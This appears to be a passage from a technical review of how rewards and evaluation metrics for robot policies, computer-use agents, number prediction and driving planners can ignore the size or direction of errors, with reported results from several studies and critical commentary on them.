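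Their method uses the comparisons to rank each group of items from worst to best, then changes the scores as little as possible so that no item scores lower than the one ranked below it. In the paper's example, four videos ranked this way have scores of 1, 3, 2 and 5. The middle two scores are out of order, so the method replaces both with their average of 2.5, rounded up to 3, which gives 1, 3, 3 and 5.

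This removes every reversal from the training data, but it can leave ties. In the example, the third video beat the second, but they now have the same score. The researchers count only reversals as conflicts, so their count of zero could leave out many ties like this. They also prove that, before rounding, the correction brings the scores closer to the truth if the comparisons are right. If the comparisons wrongly favour a robot that holds a toy above the towel, the correction can spread that mistake to the scores.

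Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the corrected data. On human-labelled tests, it picked the better of two robot videos 83.18 per cent of the time, compared with 58.33 per cent for RoboReward 4B and 60.86 per cent for RoboReward 8B. A model trained on the uncorrected labels already reached 82.44 per cent, so most of this gain came from adding comparisons to the training data. The correction mainly made the model's scores agree with its comparisons more often, raising consistency from 64.81 to 71.90 per cent.

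RoboReward 8B was still the best at scoring single videos, with an average error of 0.88 points compared with 0.96 for the new model. Wang and colleagues also used their model to guide the generation of robot videos, and people preferred these to videos from RoboReward 4B in about 69 per cent of 68 comparisons. This test involved no physical robot, so it doesn't show that the model's rewards would train a better one.

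### Scoring the direction and size of each change

More basically, a progress score that depends only on how finished the scene looks can't distinguish scenes that look equally finished. A toy held just above a towel may get the same score as a toy about to land on it. *Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores how the scene changes.

Their system learns only from successful demonstrations. It represents each video frame as a long list of numbers, and from the instruction and the preceding frames it predicts how those numbers should change over the next half-second. Let v be the predicted change, u the change that actually happens, and θ the angle between them. Apart from tiny constants that prevent division by zero, the reward is

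$$r = m\cos\theta - 0.3\,(1-m), \qquad m=\frac{\min(\lVert u\rVert,\lVert v\rVert)}{\max(\lVert u\rVert,\lVert v\rVert)}.$$

The cosine measures whether the change is in the right direction, and m measures whether it is the right size. The formula gives these scores.

| Actual change compared with the predicted one | Reward |
|---|---|
| Same direction, same size | 1 |
| 60 degrees off, same size | 0.5 |
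| Same direction, half or twice the size | 0.35 |
| Almost no change | about −0.3 |
| Opposite direction, same size | −1 |

If the system predicts that the toy should be coming down, a robot that keeps it in the air will score about −0.3 at every step, even if the scene looks finished. Zhang and colleagues prove that their reward can distinguish two changes that lead to equal progress, as long as the successful one is closer to the predicted direction and both match the predicted size equally well. The proof doesn't show that real progress models give such cases the same score, since a good model may score the two scenes differently.

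The new reward also gives different changes the same score, because it reduces a complicated change to one angle and one ratio. Every change that is 60 degrees off and the right size scores 0.5, whether it is harmless or breaks something. The ratio is unreliable when the predicted change is very small. The paper's guarantee of stability gets weaker as the changes shrink, and it excludes changes near zero. This could matter at the end of a task, when a robot that has finished and one that has stalled are both nearly still.

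The researchers tested the reward on 400 recordings of a real robot. Given one success and one failure, it scored the success higher 95 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for ROBOMETER, which combines progress with comparisons, and 41 per cent for Robo-Dopamine, which estimates progress. But 200 of the 234 successes were human demonstrations, and all 166 failures came from a trained policy. Some of the reward's accuracy may therefore come from detecting differences in how people and policies move a robot, rather than from detecting failure.

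Tests that optimised a policy against the reward are more informative. Zhang and colleagues trained policies to close a microwave in simulation, then looked at the 20 per cent of training checkpoints with the highest rewards. Policies trained with their own reward always succeeded at these checkpoints. Those trained with Robo-Dopamine succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time, so almost all of its high scores went to failed attempts.

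On four real tasks, policies guided by the new reward succeeded in 69 of 200 trials, compared with 56 for ROBOMETER, 45 for Robo-Dopamine and 34 without any reward. The improvement over no reward is clear, but the lead over ROBOMETER could be due to chance (p is about 0.16 in a simple comparison of the two rates). None of these tests included RoboReward.

### Positions where a robot fails

An average failure rate can hide a serious fault even when every success and failure is recorded correctly. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Positional Blind Spots in Vision-Language-Action Models*, An, He and colleagues (2026) studied robot policies that turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. They added one irrelevant object and moved it around the workspace, keeping everything else the same. Across five policies and two simulated benchmarks, average failure rates with the added object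 ranged from 0.15 to 0.58. The failures were concentrated in trials when the object was in particular regions, called positional blind spots.

An average can hide such a region. Suppose a policy fails 5 per cent of the time when the object is in nine-tenths of the workspace and 90 per cent of the time when it is in the remaining tenth. Its average failure rate is 13.5 per cent, the same as that of a policy that fails 13.5 per cent of the time everywhere. But in a kitchen where someone always leaves a cup in the bad region, the first policy will fail nine times out of ten. All-or-nothing scoring adds to the problem because it doesn't record how close each failure came to success.

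An and colleagues look for blind spots by dividing the workspace into a 7-by-7 grid and running the policy 20 times with the object in each square, at a different random point each time. This takes 980 runs. They then ask how much better the results fit a separate failure rate for one square than a common rate for the whole workspace:

$$\text{score} = \log\frac{\text{likelihood of the results with separate rates inside and outside the square}}{\text{likelihood of the results with one common rate}}.$$

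A square gets a score of zero if its failure rate is no higher than elsewhere. Suppose the policy fails in 30 per cent of runs outside a square. If it fails in 7 of the 20 runs inside, the score is only 0.1, because the difference could easily be due to chance. If it fails in 14, the score is 6.6, which is strong evidence of a local problem. The method returns the seven squares with the highest scores.

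To check the results, the researchers mapped the workspace on a finer 14-by-14 grid, with about ten times as many runs. On average, the search found 82 per cent of the blind spots on this map, and 64 per cent of the area it flagged really was a blind spot. Choosing positions at random found 49 per cent of the blind spots, and 37 per cent of the area flagged that way was correct.

A third method, which tried each square five times and spent the remaining runs on the ten worst, found 60 per cent of the blind spots. Five runs are too few to rule out a square, since a policy that fails there half the time still has a 19 per cent chance of failing at most once. For one policy, an 8-by-8 grid gave worse results than the 7-by-7 grid despite using more runs, and the researchers chose their standard grid based partly on that policy's results.

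The blind spots differed between policies, so the task's layout alone doesn't explain them. The study shows that the added object's position matters, but not how many failures the object caused, because it reports no failure rates without the object.

An and colleagues then collected human demonstrations with the object in the blind spots and trained the policies further on them. This reduced overall failure rates by 40 to 85 per cent. For one policy, the rate fell from 0.31 to 0.16 after one round and 0.08 after two, then rose to 0.10 after a third.

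The search is feasible because only one object moves. Two different objects in separate squares of the same grid can be arranged in 2,352 ways, and trying each arrangement 20 times would take 47,040 runs.

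## Clicks and digits: scores that ignore the size of a miss

All-or-nothing scores don't record how close a robot came to success, and the usual reward for software agents that operate computers has the same fault. The agent receives a screenshot and an instruction, such as "open the colour picker", and outputs the coordinates of a click. Many developers train it with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for a click inside the target and 0 for any other click.

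For a button 40 pixels wide and 20 pixels high, a click at the centre and a click 1 pixel inside the right edge both score 1. A click 1 pixel outside that edge and a click 900 pixels to the right of the centre both score 0. The scoring rule creates these ties, so more screenshots would not break them.

The tie between the two hits does no harm at the time, because software responds the same way to a click anywhere on a button, but the tie between the two misses slows learning. Training usually compares several clicks for each instruction, often eight. If all eight miss, they all score 0 and the agent learns nothing from them, even if one missed by a single pixel.

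*UI-AGILE* (Lian, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. The agent trained on two examples at a time, and in the first pass through the data it hit both targets at the first attempt in only 61.8 per cent of steps. It missed at least one in the rest, so between 19.1 and 38.2 per cent of the examples would have taught it nothing.

### Box overlap

Some agents output a box around the target instead of a point, and developers can score the box by its overlap with the true one. The usual measure is the area that the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the predicted box is the same size as the button but lies s pixels to the right, the overlap is

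$$\text{overlap}(s)=\frac{40-s}{40+s}\ \text{ for } s\le 40, \qquad \text{overlap}(s)=0\ \text{ for } s>40.$$

A shift of 10 pixels gives an overlap score of 0.6, and a shift of 39 gives 0.01. Once the boxes no longer touch, the score is 0 whether the shift is 41 pixels or 900. If the developer gives a reward only when the score exceeds 0.5, a box that is 14 pixels off gets no reward, although its centre is still on the button.

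Overlap can also be low for a helpful step. The agent in *GUI-Spotlight*, by Lei, Xu and colleagues (2025), zooms in on parts of the screen before it clicks, and one of its rewards is the overlap between its crop and the target. A 400-by-200-pixel crop that contains the whole button has an overlap of only 0.01. Accuracy rose substantially when the researchers reduced this reward's weight relative to another, which is 1 if the agent selects a quarter of the image that contains the target. They suggest that choosing a quarter is easier than giving exact corners, but the tiny overlap scores may also have contributed.

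### Rewards that depend on distance

Lian and colleagues grade the hits. Let d be 0 at the centre of the target and 1 at its edge, measured along whichever axis is further off relative to the target's size. The reward is

$$R = 1+e^{-C d^2}\ \text{ inside the target}, \qquad R=0\ \text{ outside it},$$

where the constant C controls how quickly the bonus for accuracy falls.

Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-G²*, grade the misses as well. Their agent predicts a box, and the first part of its reward depends on how far the centre of that box is from the centre of the target, by Δx horizontally and Δy vertically:

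$$R_{\text{point}}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left[\left(\frac{\Delta x}{\sigma_x}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\Delta y}{\sigma_y}\right)^2\right]\right).$$

In the main experiments, σ_x is half the target's width and σ_y is half its height, so the same error lowers the reward more on a small icon than on a large panel. The second part measures the overlap between the predicted box and the target, each treated as a bell-shaped distribution. If the predicted box is the right size, this part has the same formula as the first, with 1/8 in place of 1/2, so it falls more slowly as the error grows. The total reward is the sum of the two parts.

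Feizi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations*, tried two other designs. Their continuous reward divides the distance from the click to the target by the greatest possible distance, then subtracts the result from 1. Their graded reward has six levels, from −1 for a distant miss to 1 for a click well inside the target.

The table applies these formulas to the four clicks, assuming that C is 1, the box predicted under GUI-G² is the right size, and the furthest point on the screen is 2,000 pixels from the button.

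| Click | Inside or outside | UI-AGILE | GUI-G² | Continuous (Feizi and colleagues) | Six steps (Feizi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 pixel inside the edge | 1 | 1.41 | 1.53 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 pixel outside the edge | 0 | 0 | 1.45 | 0.9995 | −0.1 |
| 900 pixels from the centre | 0 | 0 | about 0 | 0.56 | −0.5 |

Each of these rewards still gives some different clicks the same or nearly the same score. UI-AGILE's gives both misses 0. GUI-G² separates them, but its reward falls so fast that misses of 500 and 900 pixels both score practically 0. The continuous reward separates near misses from distant ones but hardly separates a near miss from a hit, the one distinction the inside-or-outside reward makes well.

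With six steps, every miss of up to 200 pixels on this screen earns −0.1. Feizi and colleagues examined 10,000 errors that their models made on training data, and half of them fell in this nearest band. (The centre of the button earns only 0.5 because the formula divides its distance from the nearest edge by half the button's diameter. If "diameter" means the diagonal, no click on a target more than about 1.7 times as wide as it is high can earn the top score.)

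### Measured gains and contrary results

The largest reported gain comes from GUI-G². On ScreenSpot-v2, a test with screenshots from phones, computers and websites, the new reward led to 93.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 87.4 per cent for the inside-or-outside reward and 85.8 per cent for a reward for an overlap above 0.5. When Tang and colleagues gave the GUI-G² reward only for hits, accuracy was 88.4 per cent, so grading the hits added about one percentage point and extending the reward to misses added almost five.

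The researchers also tracked ten difficult examples during training. Under the new reward, the average distance from the target fell steadily from 290 to 150 pixels, while under the inside-or-outside rewards it fluctuated between 200 and 400. Scaling the reward to the target also helped. With the same σ for every target, accuracy was only 87.8 per cent.

There are two reasons to doubt the exact size of the gain. First, the model scored 88.8 per cent before any of this training, so the inside-or-outside reward appears to have made it worse, which is not typical. When Feizi and colleagues trained a smaller model with an inside-or-outside reward, its accuracy on the same test rose from 81.8 to 88.9 per cent. Compared with the untrained model, the gain from GUI-G² is 4.5 points instead of 5.9. Second, the GUI-G² paper gives accuracies of 93.3 and 91.4 per cent for two settings of σ whose printed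 formulas are identical. If that isn't a misprint, differences of a point or two in this study may be due to chance.

Lian and colleagues report that their reward improved accuracy by 10 per cent on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test with high-resolution screenshots of professional software. They use relative percentages elsewhere in the paper, so this probably means a rise from about 34.5 to 37.9 per cent. For examples where every click misses, they also crop the screenshot to a smaller area that still contains the target and let the agent try again. This method doesn't score the misses, but it improved accuracy by 12.4 per cent on the same test, slightly more than the new reward did.

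Lei and colleagues found the opposite for a reward much like UI-AGILE's. In runs of 400 training steps, giving a bonus for clicks near the centre led to marginally lower accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro than rewarding every hit equally. This is evidence against grading hits, but it doesn't test whether grading misses helps, because both versions gave every miss 0. ScreenSpot-Pro also counts any click inside the target as correct, so moving a successful click closer to the centre doesn't raise the score.

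In the study by Feizi and colleagues, the inside-or-outside reward was more stable than the continuous one. This may be because a click 1 pixel outside the button earned only 0.0005 less than a hit, as the table shows, and their training algorithm doesn't rescale the differences between rewards. The algorithm behind GUI-G² divides those differences by the spread of the eight scores, which magnifies small differences. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this continuous reward than against continuous rewards in general.

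Feizi and colleagues chose six steps after comparing four levels of detail on three tests. Average accuracy was 65.1 per cent with two steps (inside or outside), 65.2 with four, 65.2 with six and 64.8 with eight. On ScreenSpot-Pro, two steps scored 52.4 per cent and six scored 51.6. These differences are too small to favour any number of steps. The choice of reward may also have had little effect because supervised training on 700,000 examples had already produced a strong model. For the final 3-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning raised average accuracy on five tests only from 66.4 to 68.4 per cent.

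Grading misses by distance is most useful for an agent that still misses often. But distance is only a proxy for the harm a miss does. A click 1 pixel outside "Save" may land on "Delete", while a click 900 pixels away may land on an empty background and do nothing. A reward based only on distance gives the first click a higher score.

### The probability of the correct digit

Click agents usually write their coordinates as text, and cross-entropy, the standard loss for supervised training, also ignores how far off a wrong digit is. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct token. Suppose the correct digit is 2 and the model gives it a probability of 0.1. The loss is 2.30 whether the model puts the remaining 0.9 on 3 or on 9.

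Averaged over many examples, cross-entropy is lowest only when the model predicts the true probabilities. But it does not account for how far a wrong answer is from the right one, which matters while the model is still making mistakes.

Number token loss, which Zausinger, Pennig and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds the average distance between the predicted digit and the correct digit g:

$$L = -\log p(g) + \alpha\sum_{v=0}^{9}\hat p(v)\,|v-g|.$$

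Here p̂(v) is the probability of the digit v among the ten digits, and α sets the weight of the new term. The sum is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 if the 0.9 probability is on 3, and 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 if it is on 9.

DIST²Loss (2026) adds a different term, which trains the model towards a target that spreads some probability to nearby digits. In a version where the weights fall exponentially with distance, the target for a correct digit of 2 might put 48 per cent of the probability on 2, 18 per cent each on 1 and 3, and almost nothing on 9. This should make the model less certain of its digits, and *DEL* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) found that it did. The entropy of the digits, a measure of uncertainty, was about 0.1 with cross-entropy alone and above 1 with DIST²Loss, whereas number token loss reduced it.

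Zheng and colleagues propose a third method, digit entropy loss (DEL), which has no distance term. It multiplies each digit's probability by a penalty that depends on how well the model classifies that digit as right or wrong. It also gives more weight to digits in higher places, so an error in the hundreds digit raises the loss more than one in the units digit. The team trained five models with each loss and tested them on seven sets of mathematics problems. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

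| Model | Cross-entropy | Number token loss | DIST²Loss | DEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 45.2 | 47.4 | 47.6 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 52.8 | 53.8 | 53.1 | 55.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.2 | 55.6 | 54.6 | 56.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.3 | 68.8 | 69.2 | 70.6 |

Both distance-based losses beat cross-entropy for every model. DEL beat them both, even though it treats 3 and 9 as equally wrong when the answer is 2. Adding the distance term from number token loss to a basic version of DEL lowered the smallest model's average accuracy from 55.1 to 54.3 per cent. The researchers argue that digits are often symbols rather than quantities, as in dates, addresses and serial numbers, in which case the distance between them means little. However, the drop is small, and the comparison used only one model.

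These accuracies also ignore the size of a miss, because 41 and 4,000 count as equally wrong when the answer is 42. Zheng and colleagues therefore measured error size on GSM8K, using a logarithmic scale so that a few huge numbers would not dominate. Number token loss reduced the average digit error in every place from the units to the ten thousands, but it raised the whole-number error from 0.72 with cross-entropy to 0.78. DEL reduced the whole-number error to 0.63.

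The distance between two numbers can differ greatly from the distances between their digits, which may explain this result. If the answer is 200, then 199 is off by only 1, but its digits are off by 1, 9 and 9, a total of 19. The digits of 900 are off by only 7 in total. A loss that adds up distances digit by digit therefore penalises 199 more than 900.

Cosine similarity, a common way to compare two lists of numbers, discards size altogether. It measures the angle between two vectors:

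$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

If the correct vector is (3, 4), cosine similarity gives both (3, 4) and (30, 40) a score of 1, because it divides out the vectors' lengths. This is useful when only direction matters. But if the vector is a robot's movement in centimetres, the second prediction moves the arm 50 centimetres instead of 5 and still gets a perfect score. Developers can catch this error by also comparing the lengths, as Dream2Reward does for robot videos. Squared error also distinguishes the two predictions, scoring them 0 and 2,025, though it has a different weakness when a forecast puts a storm in the wrong place.

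### Smaller targets and larger numbers

Ignoring the size of a miss is likely to do more harm after a distribution shift. Suppose two agents aim at the centre of the 40-pixel button, and their horizontal errors follow normal distributions with standard deviations of 8 and 4 pixels. Ignoring vertical errors, the first agent hits the button 98.8 per cent of the time and the second almost 100 per cent, so an inside-or-outside reward hardly distinguishes them. On a button half as wide, the first hits 78.9 per cent of the time and the second 98.8 per cent. A click near the edge is also more likely than one near the centre to miss if the layout moves by a few pixels.

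The direct evidence from these studies is thin and mixed. In UI-AGILE, the graded reward helped more on the high-resolution ScreenSpot-Pro than on ScreenSpot-v2, where it made only a slight difference. That fits the argument, but Lian and colleagues note that accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 already had little room to rise. The inside-or-outside reward did slightly better in the other two comparisons on ScreenSpot-Pro, by Lei and colleagues and by Feizi and colleagues.

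Tang and colleagues compared GUI-G² with the inside-or-outside reward on ScreenSpot-v2. On ScreenSpot-Pro, GUI-G² scored 47.5 per cent and the original model scored 26.8, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from grading the misses. SE-GUI, another agent with a distance-based reward, scored 47.3 per cent on that benchmark, although GUI-G² had led it by three points on ScreenSpot-v2.

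High resolution also makes the task harder for reasons that have little to do with the reward. When Lian and colleagues cropped the ScreenSpot-Pro screenshots to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels around the targets, an existing agent's accuracy rose from 31.6 to 56.0 per cent without retraining. Comparing results across screen resolutions therefore can't isolate the effect of the reward. A better test would keep the screenshots fixed and rescore the same clicks against targets shrunk to half their width and height. This needs no new data and would distinguish the two agents in the example above.

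Some existing tests are too lenient to detect such differences. Lian and colleagues also used AndroidControl, a set of phone tasks, with a rule that accepts any click within 14 per cent of the screen's width of the correct point. On a screen 1,080 pixels wide, that is 151 pixels, enough to count a click on a neighbouring button as correct.

For numbers, the closest evidence is the accuracy of individual digits on GSM8K. DIST²Loss predicted the ten-thousands digit correctly 53.2 per cent of the time, while cross-entropy, number token loss and DEL each reached 61.7 per cent. Few of these answers have digits in such high places, but this doesn't show that the numbers were outside the training range. To test numbers outside that range, researchers could train models on problems with answers below 1,000, test them on problems with larger answers, and report the size of the errors as well as the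 share of correct answers.

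## Driving models ranked by distance from the human path

A reward that checks only whether a click lands inside its target ignores how far off a miss is. The usual score for a driving model measures how far its path is from the human driver's, but ignores the direction of the error. These models are end-to-end planners, neural networks that turn camera images into a path for the next few seconds. Developers test them in two ways.

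In open-loop testing, the developer plays back a recording of a human driver, asks the model for a plan at each moment, and compares the plan with the path the human took. The car never follows the plan, so even after a bad plan the model sees the next image in the recording. In closed-loop testing, the model drives, and its actions determine what it sees next. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) calls this the more faithful measure of driving quality, but adds that safety confines it to simulation. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that simulators also differ from real roads, need a lot of computation and give results that vary between runs. Open-loop tests need little computation and give repeatable results.

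The usual open-loop score is displacement error. If the human was at position p_t at time step t and the model planned to be at p̂_t, the average and final displacement errors over T steps are

$$\text{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat p_t-p_t\rVert, \qquad \text{FDE}=\lVert \hat p_T-p_T\rVert.$$

Suppose the human drives with 40 cm between the car and the kerb on one side, and 40 cm between the car and the oncoming lane on the other. A plan that runs half a metre closer to the kerb all the way hits it, and one that runs half a metre closer to the oncoming traffic risks a head-on collision. A third plan that keeps to the human's path but stays half a metre behind may be perfectly safe. All three have average and final errors of 0.5 m, because the formula includes neither the kerb nor the other cars.

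The average also doesn't show when an error occurs. A plan that is 0.5 m off at each of six points has the same ADE as one that matches the human path at five points and ends 3 m away, though their FDEs differ. A safe plan can also score badly, because the recorded path is only one driver's choice. A model that sensibly changes lane when the human didn't may be 3 m off.

### How small errors add up

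Suppose two models drive at 10 metres per second, each with a heading that is 1 degree wrong. One always errs to the left, and the other switches between left and right every second. In an open-loop test, every plan starts from the human's position, so both models are 17 cm off after each second. If they drive by themselves without correction, the alternating model never strays more than 17 cm, while the other is 1.7 m off course after ten seconds.

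A good driver who drifts off course would notice and steer back. But a model trained only on competent human driving has had few training examples from off-course positions, so it is more likely to make another mistake there. This is a policy-induced shift, like the one that occurs when a language model optimises a reward model's scores.

A simple calculation shows how much an open-loop test can miss. Suppose that at each step a model has a small probability ε of making a mistake from which it can't recover. Over T steps, the expected number of bad steps is

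$$\text{open loop: } \varepsilon T, \qquad \text{closed loop: about } \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon T^2.$$

The open-loop test puts the car back on the recorded path after every mistake, whereas in closed loop every step after the first mistake is bad. If ε is 0.001 and T is 100, the model averages 0.1 bad steps in the open-loop test and about 5 in closed loop. Real models can recover from some mistakes, so this exaggerates the difference.

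### Equal errors and unequal driving

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 networks to steer through a town in CARLA, a driving simulator, and compared each network's squared steering error on recordings with its success in driving to a destination. Among the half of the networks with the lowest errors in an unfamiliar town, the strength of the correlation was just 0.39. Two networks had the same error in that town, 0.0066, but one completed 4 per cent of its drives and the other 56 per cent.

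In another pair of networks with similar errors, one crashed in every trial, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most of its drives. A large but brief steering error in a turn can cause a crash yet hardly change the average error. Averaging also obscured differences in turns on recordings from real roads. Three models predicted the driver's action correctly in 90.0 to 90.4 per cent of cases on straight stretches, but in 32.4 to 50.7 per cent in turns.

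Testing the networks on views from outside the expert's path worked better. When Codevilla and colleagues added images from cameras facing 30 degrees left and right, the correlation with driving success rose to 0.77. These images show roughly the view from a car pointing the wrong way, so they test whether a network can steer back. Adding up errors over several steps, which should reveal a steady bias, did no better than the plain absolute error (0.61).

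### A planner without cameras

Many later planners competed on nuScenes, a set of recordings from real roads. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) reported that a small network could match them without camera or laser data. The network received only information such as the car's velocity and past path, and it reduced the average displacement error by about 20 per cent.

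Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) objected in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* that the past path came from a human driver and could reveal the answer. They removed it, leaving the car's speed, acceleration, heading and a driving command. Their network, Ego-MLP, still did as well as UniAD and VAD, two leading planners that use cameras. The researchers also counted how often plans ran into the edge of the road.

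| Planner | Average displacement error | Plans that hit an obstacle | Plans that hit the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD, cameras and the car's own motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD, cameras and the car's own motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| UniAD, cameras only | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |

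The version of UniAD that relied on its cameras had almost three times the displacement error of Ego-MLP, yet it hit the road edge less often. The new road-edge measure is imperfect, because a car can drive over some of the marked edges and the human drivers occasionally did.

In about 74 per cent of the nuScenes data, the car is driving straight on, and keeping the same speed and direction is usually right. The car's current motion and the camera images therefore predict the same path most of the time. To test how much the driving model VAD relied on each, Li and colleagues gave it blank images. It could no longer detect anything, but its plans got only slightly worse by the usual scores. When they set the car's input speed to 100 metres per second, VAD planned wildly impractical paths. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also warns that an average over such unbalanced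 data can hide what a model does in dangerous moments.

### Displacement error and closed-loop driving

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, May 2026) collected published results for planners tested both open-loop and closed-loop. The closed-loop results came from Bench2Drive, which has 220 short routes in CARLA. Its driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence. A car that finishes the route but hits another vehicle (0.60) and runs a red light (0.70) scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42.

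| Planner | Displacement error | Driving score | Routes completed without an offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.73 | 37.72 | 9.54% |
| Hydra-MDP | 0.82 | 52.80 | 30.73% |
| VAD | 0.91 | 39.42 | 10.00% |
| Hydra-NeXt | 0.92 | 65.89 | 48.20% |
| ThinkTwice | 0.95 | 39.88 | 28.14% |
| DriveAdapter | 1.01 | 42.91 | 30.71% |
| TCP | 1.70 | 23.63 | 7.72% |

UniAD had the smallest displacement error but the second-worst driving score, while Hydra-NeXt had the best driving score with an error a quarter larger. If displacement error ranked planners perfectly, its rank correlation with the driving score would be −1. Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.36, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.43). The figures in the table give about −0.14, so the published coefficient may be wrong, but the conclusion is the same.

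The study found a much closer relationship with the score from NAVSIM, a benchmark that checks each four-second plan in a simple simulation of a recorded scene. The score is

$$\text{PDMS}= NC\times DAC\times\frac{5\,TTC+2\,C+5\,EP}{12}.$$

NC falls to zero if the plan causes a collision, and DAC falls to zero if the plan leaves the drivable area. The other terms reward a safe time to collision (TTC), comfort (C) and progress (EP). A plan that hits the kerb or an oncoming car therefore scores zero, however close it is to the human path. But the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the model does, and the model never has to drive on from the situations its own plan creates.

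| Planner | NAVSIM score | Progress | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 91.3 | 83.02 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 89.15 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 84.3 | 66.77 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 76.15 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 81.8 | 73.86 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 81.9 | 61.71 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 78.7 | 59.95 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 78.8 | 45.81 |

Across these eight planners, the rank correlation was 0.90 (p = 0.002). Three pairs are still in the wrong order. SparseDriveV2 drove better than DriveSuprim, and SafeDrive came third on NAVSIM but drove worse than both VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt.

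Excessive caution, which would earn penalties for driving too slowly, is a doubtful explanation for SafeDrive's result. Wang and colleagues propose it, but by their own account the scoring rules behind these eight results don't include slow driving in the driving score. (That is also why Hydra-NeXt has 73.86 here and 65.89 in the other table.) SafeDrive also made more progress on NAVSIM than the two planners that overtook it, and it beat them on collisions, drivable area and time to collision, so no reweighting of those measures would correct the order.

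### What seven or eight planners can show

By a standard approximation, a correlation of −0.36 from seven planners is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.9 to 0.5, so it doesn't prove that displacement error is useless. Removing TCP, the worst planner on both measures, changes the correlation in the table from −0.14 to 0.37, which would mean that larger errors went with better driving. The correlation of 0.90 is compatible with true values from about 0.5 to nearly 1, so it is good evidence of a positive relationship but leaves its strength uncertain.

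The two correlations also come from different sets of planners and different scoring rules. Only UniAD, Hydra-MDP and Hydra-NeXt appear in both tables. Displacement error ranks these three in the reverse order of their driving performance, and NAVSIM ranks them correctly, which weakly supports the study's conclusion.

NAVSIM's correlation with the driving score was lower, at 0.6, among its top four planners, which are the ones a leaderboard mostly has to separate. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since the same planner's driving score can vary by about 5 points between runs, and SparseDriveV2 led DriveSuprim by only 6. Eight planners are also too few to show which parts of the NAVSIM score matter. Multiplying NC, DAC and EP gave the same correlation of 0.90, and so did adding DAC and EP.

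Open-loop loss may be more useful for comparing versions of one design. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 report from Waymo in which open-loop loss and closed-loop failures followed a regular mathematical relationship as the company increased data and computation. The relationship did not hold across different designs.

*DriveHierarchy* (2026) tested a different kind of open-loop ability. It asked 15 vision-language models questions about recorded traffic scenes, then had them drive in 100 simulated scenarios. The rank correlation between question-answering and driving performance was 0.664 for questions about a single moment, 0.596 for questions that required combining views or moments, and 0.418 for questions about what would happen next. With 15 models, the 0.418 correlation could be due to chance. The study concludes that closed-loop driving is related to open-loop ability but "not determined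 by it".

Most of these models could hardly drive, which limits the conclusions the ranking can support. The best had an average driving score of 12.6, and nine scored below 1.3. One experiment provides more direct evidence that the abilities are connected. Training a model on the kinds of questions it had answered badly raised its driving score from 0.9 to 8.0, although the training included no closed-loop driving.

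### Leading models that fail simple turns

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) tested whether planners with near-human NAVSIM scores could make an ordinary 90-degree turn. The test used 269 turns from AlpaSim, Odyssey and HUGSIM, three simulators that reconstruct photorealistic scenes from real drives. The human figures come from replaying the original drives.

| Planner | NAVSIM score | Turns passed, AlpaSim | Turns passed, Odyssey | Turns passed, HUGSIM |
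|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 13.2% | 37.8% | 54.3% |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 8.9% | 33.3% | 68.1% |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 18.6% | 12.9% | 41.9% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54.2% | 40.6% | 51.3% |
| Human | 94.6 | 100% | 89.4% | 88.0% |

The plans of these four models succeeded under a stricter rule 86 to 95 per cent of the time on NAVSIM's own recordings of turns. The model called garage had the lowest NAVSIM score of the four but passed the most turns on average.

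NAVSIM did not reveal the problem because it tests models only in or near positions that the human driver reached. In about half of its turn recordings, the car is already turning and the models only have to continue. When the turn hasn't started, a plan that goes straight often stays on the road for the full four seconds. In one example where the human turned right by 50 degrees, a plan that turned right scored 0.98 and a plan that went almost straight scored 0.95.

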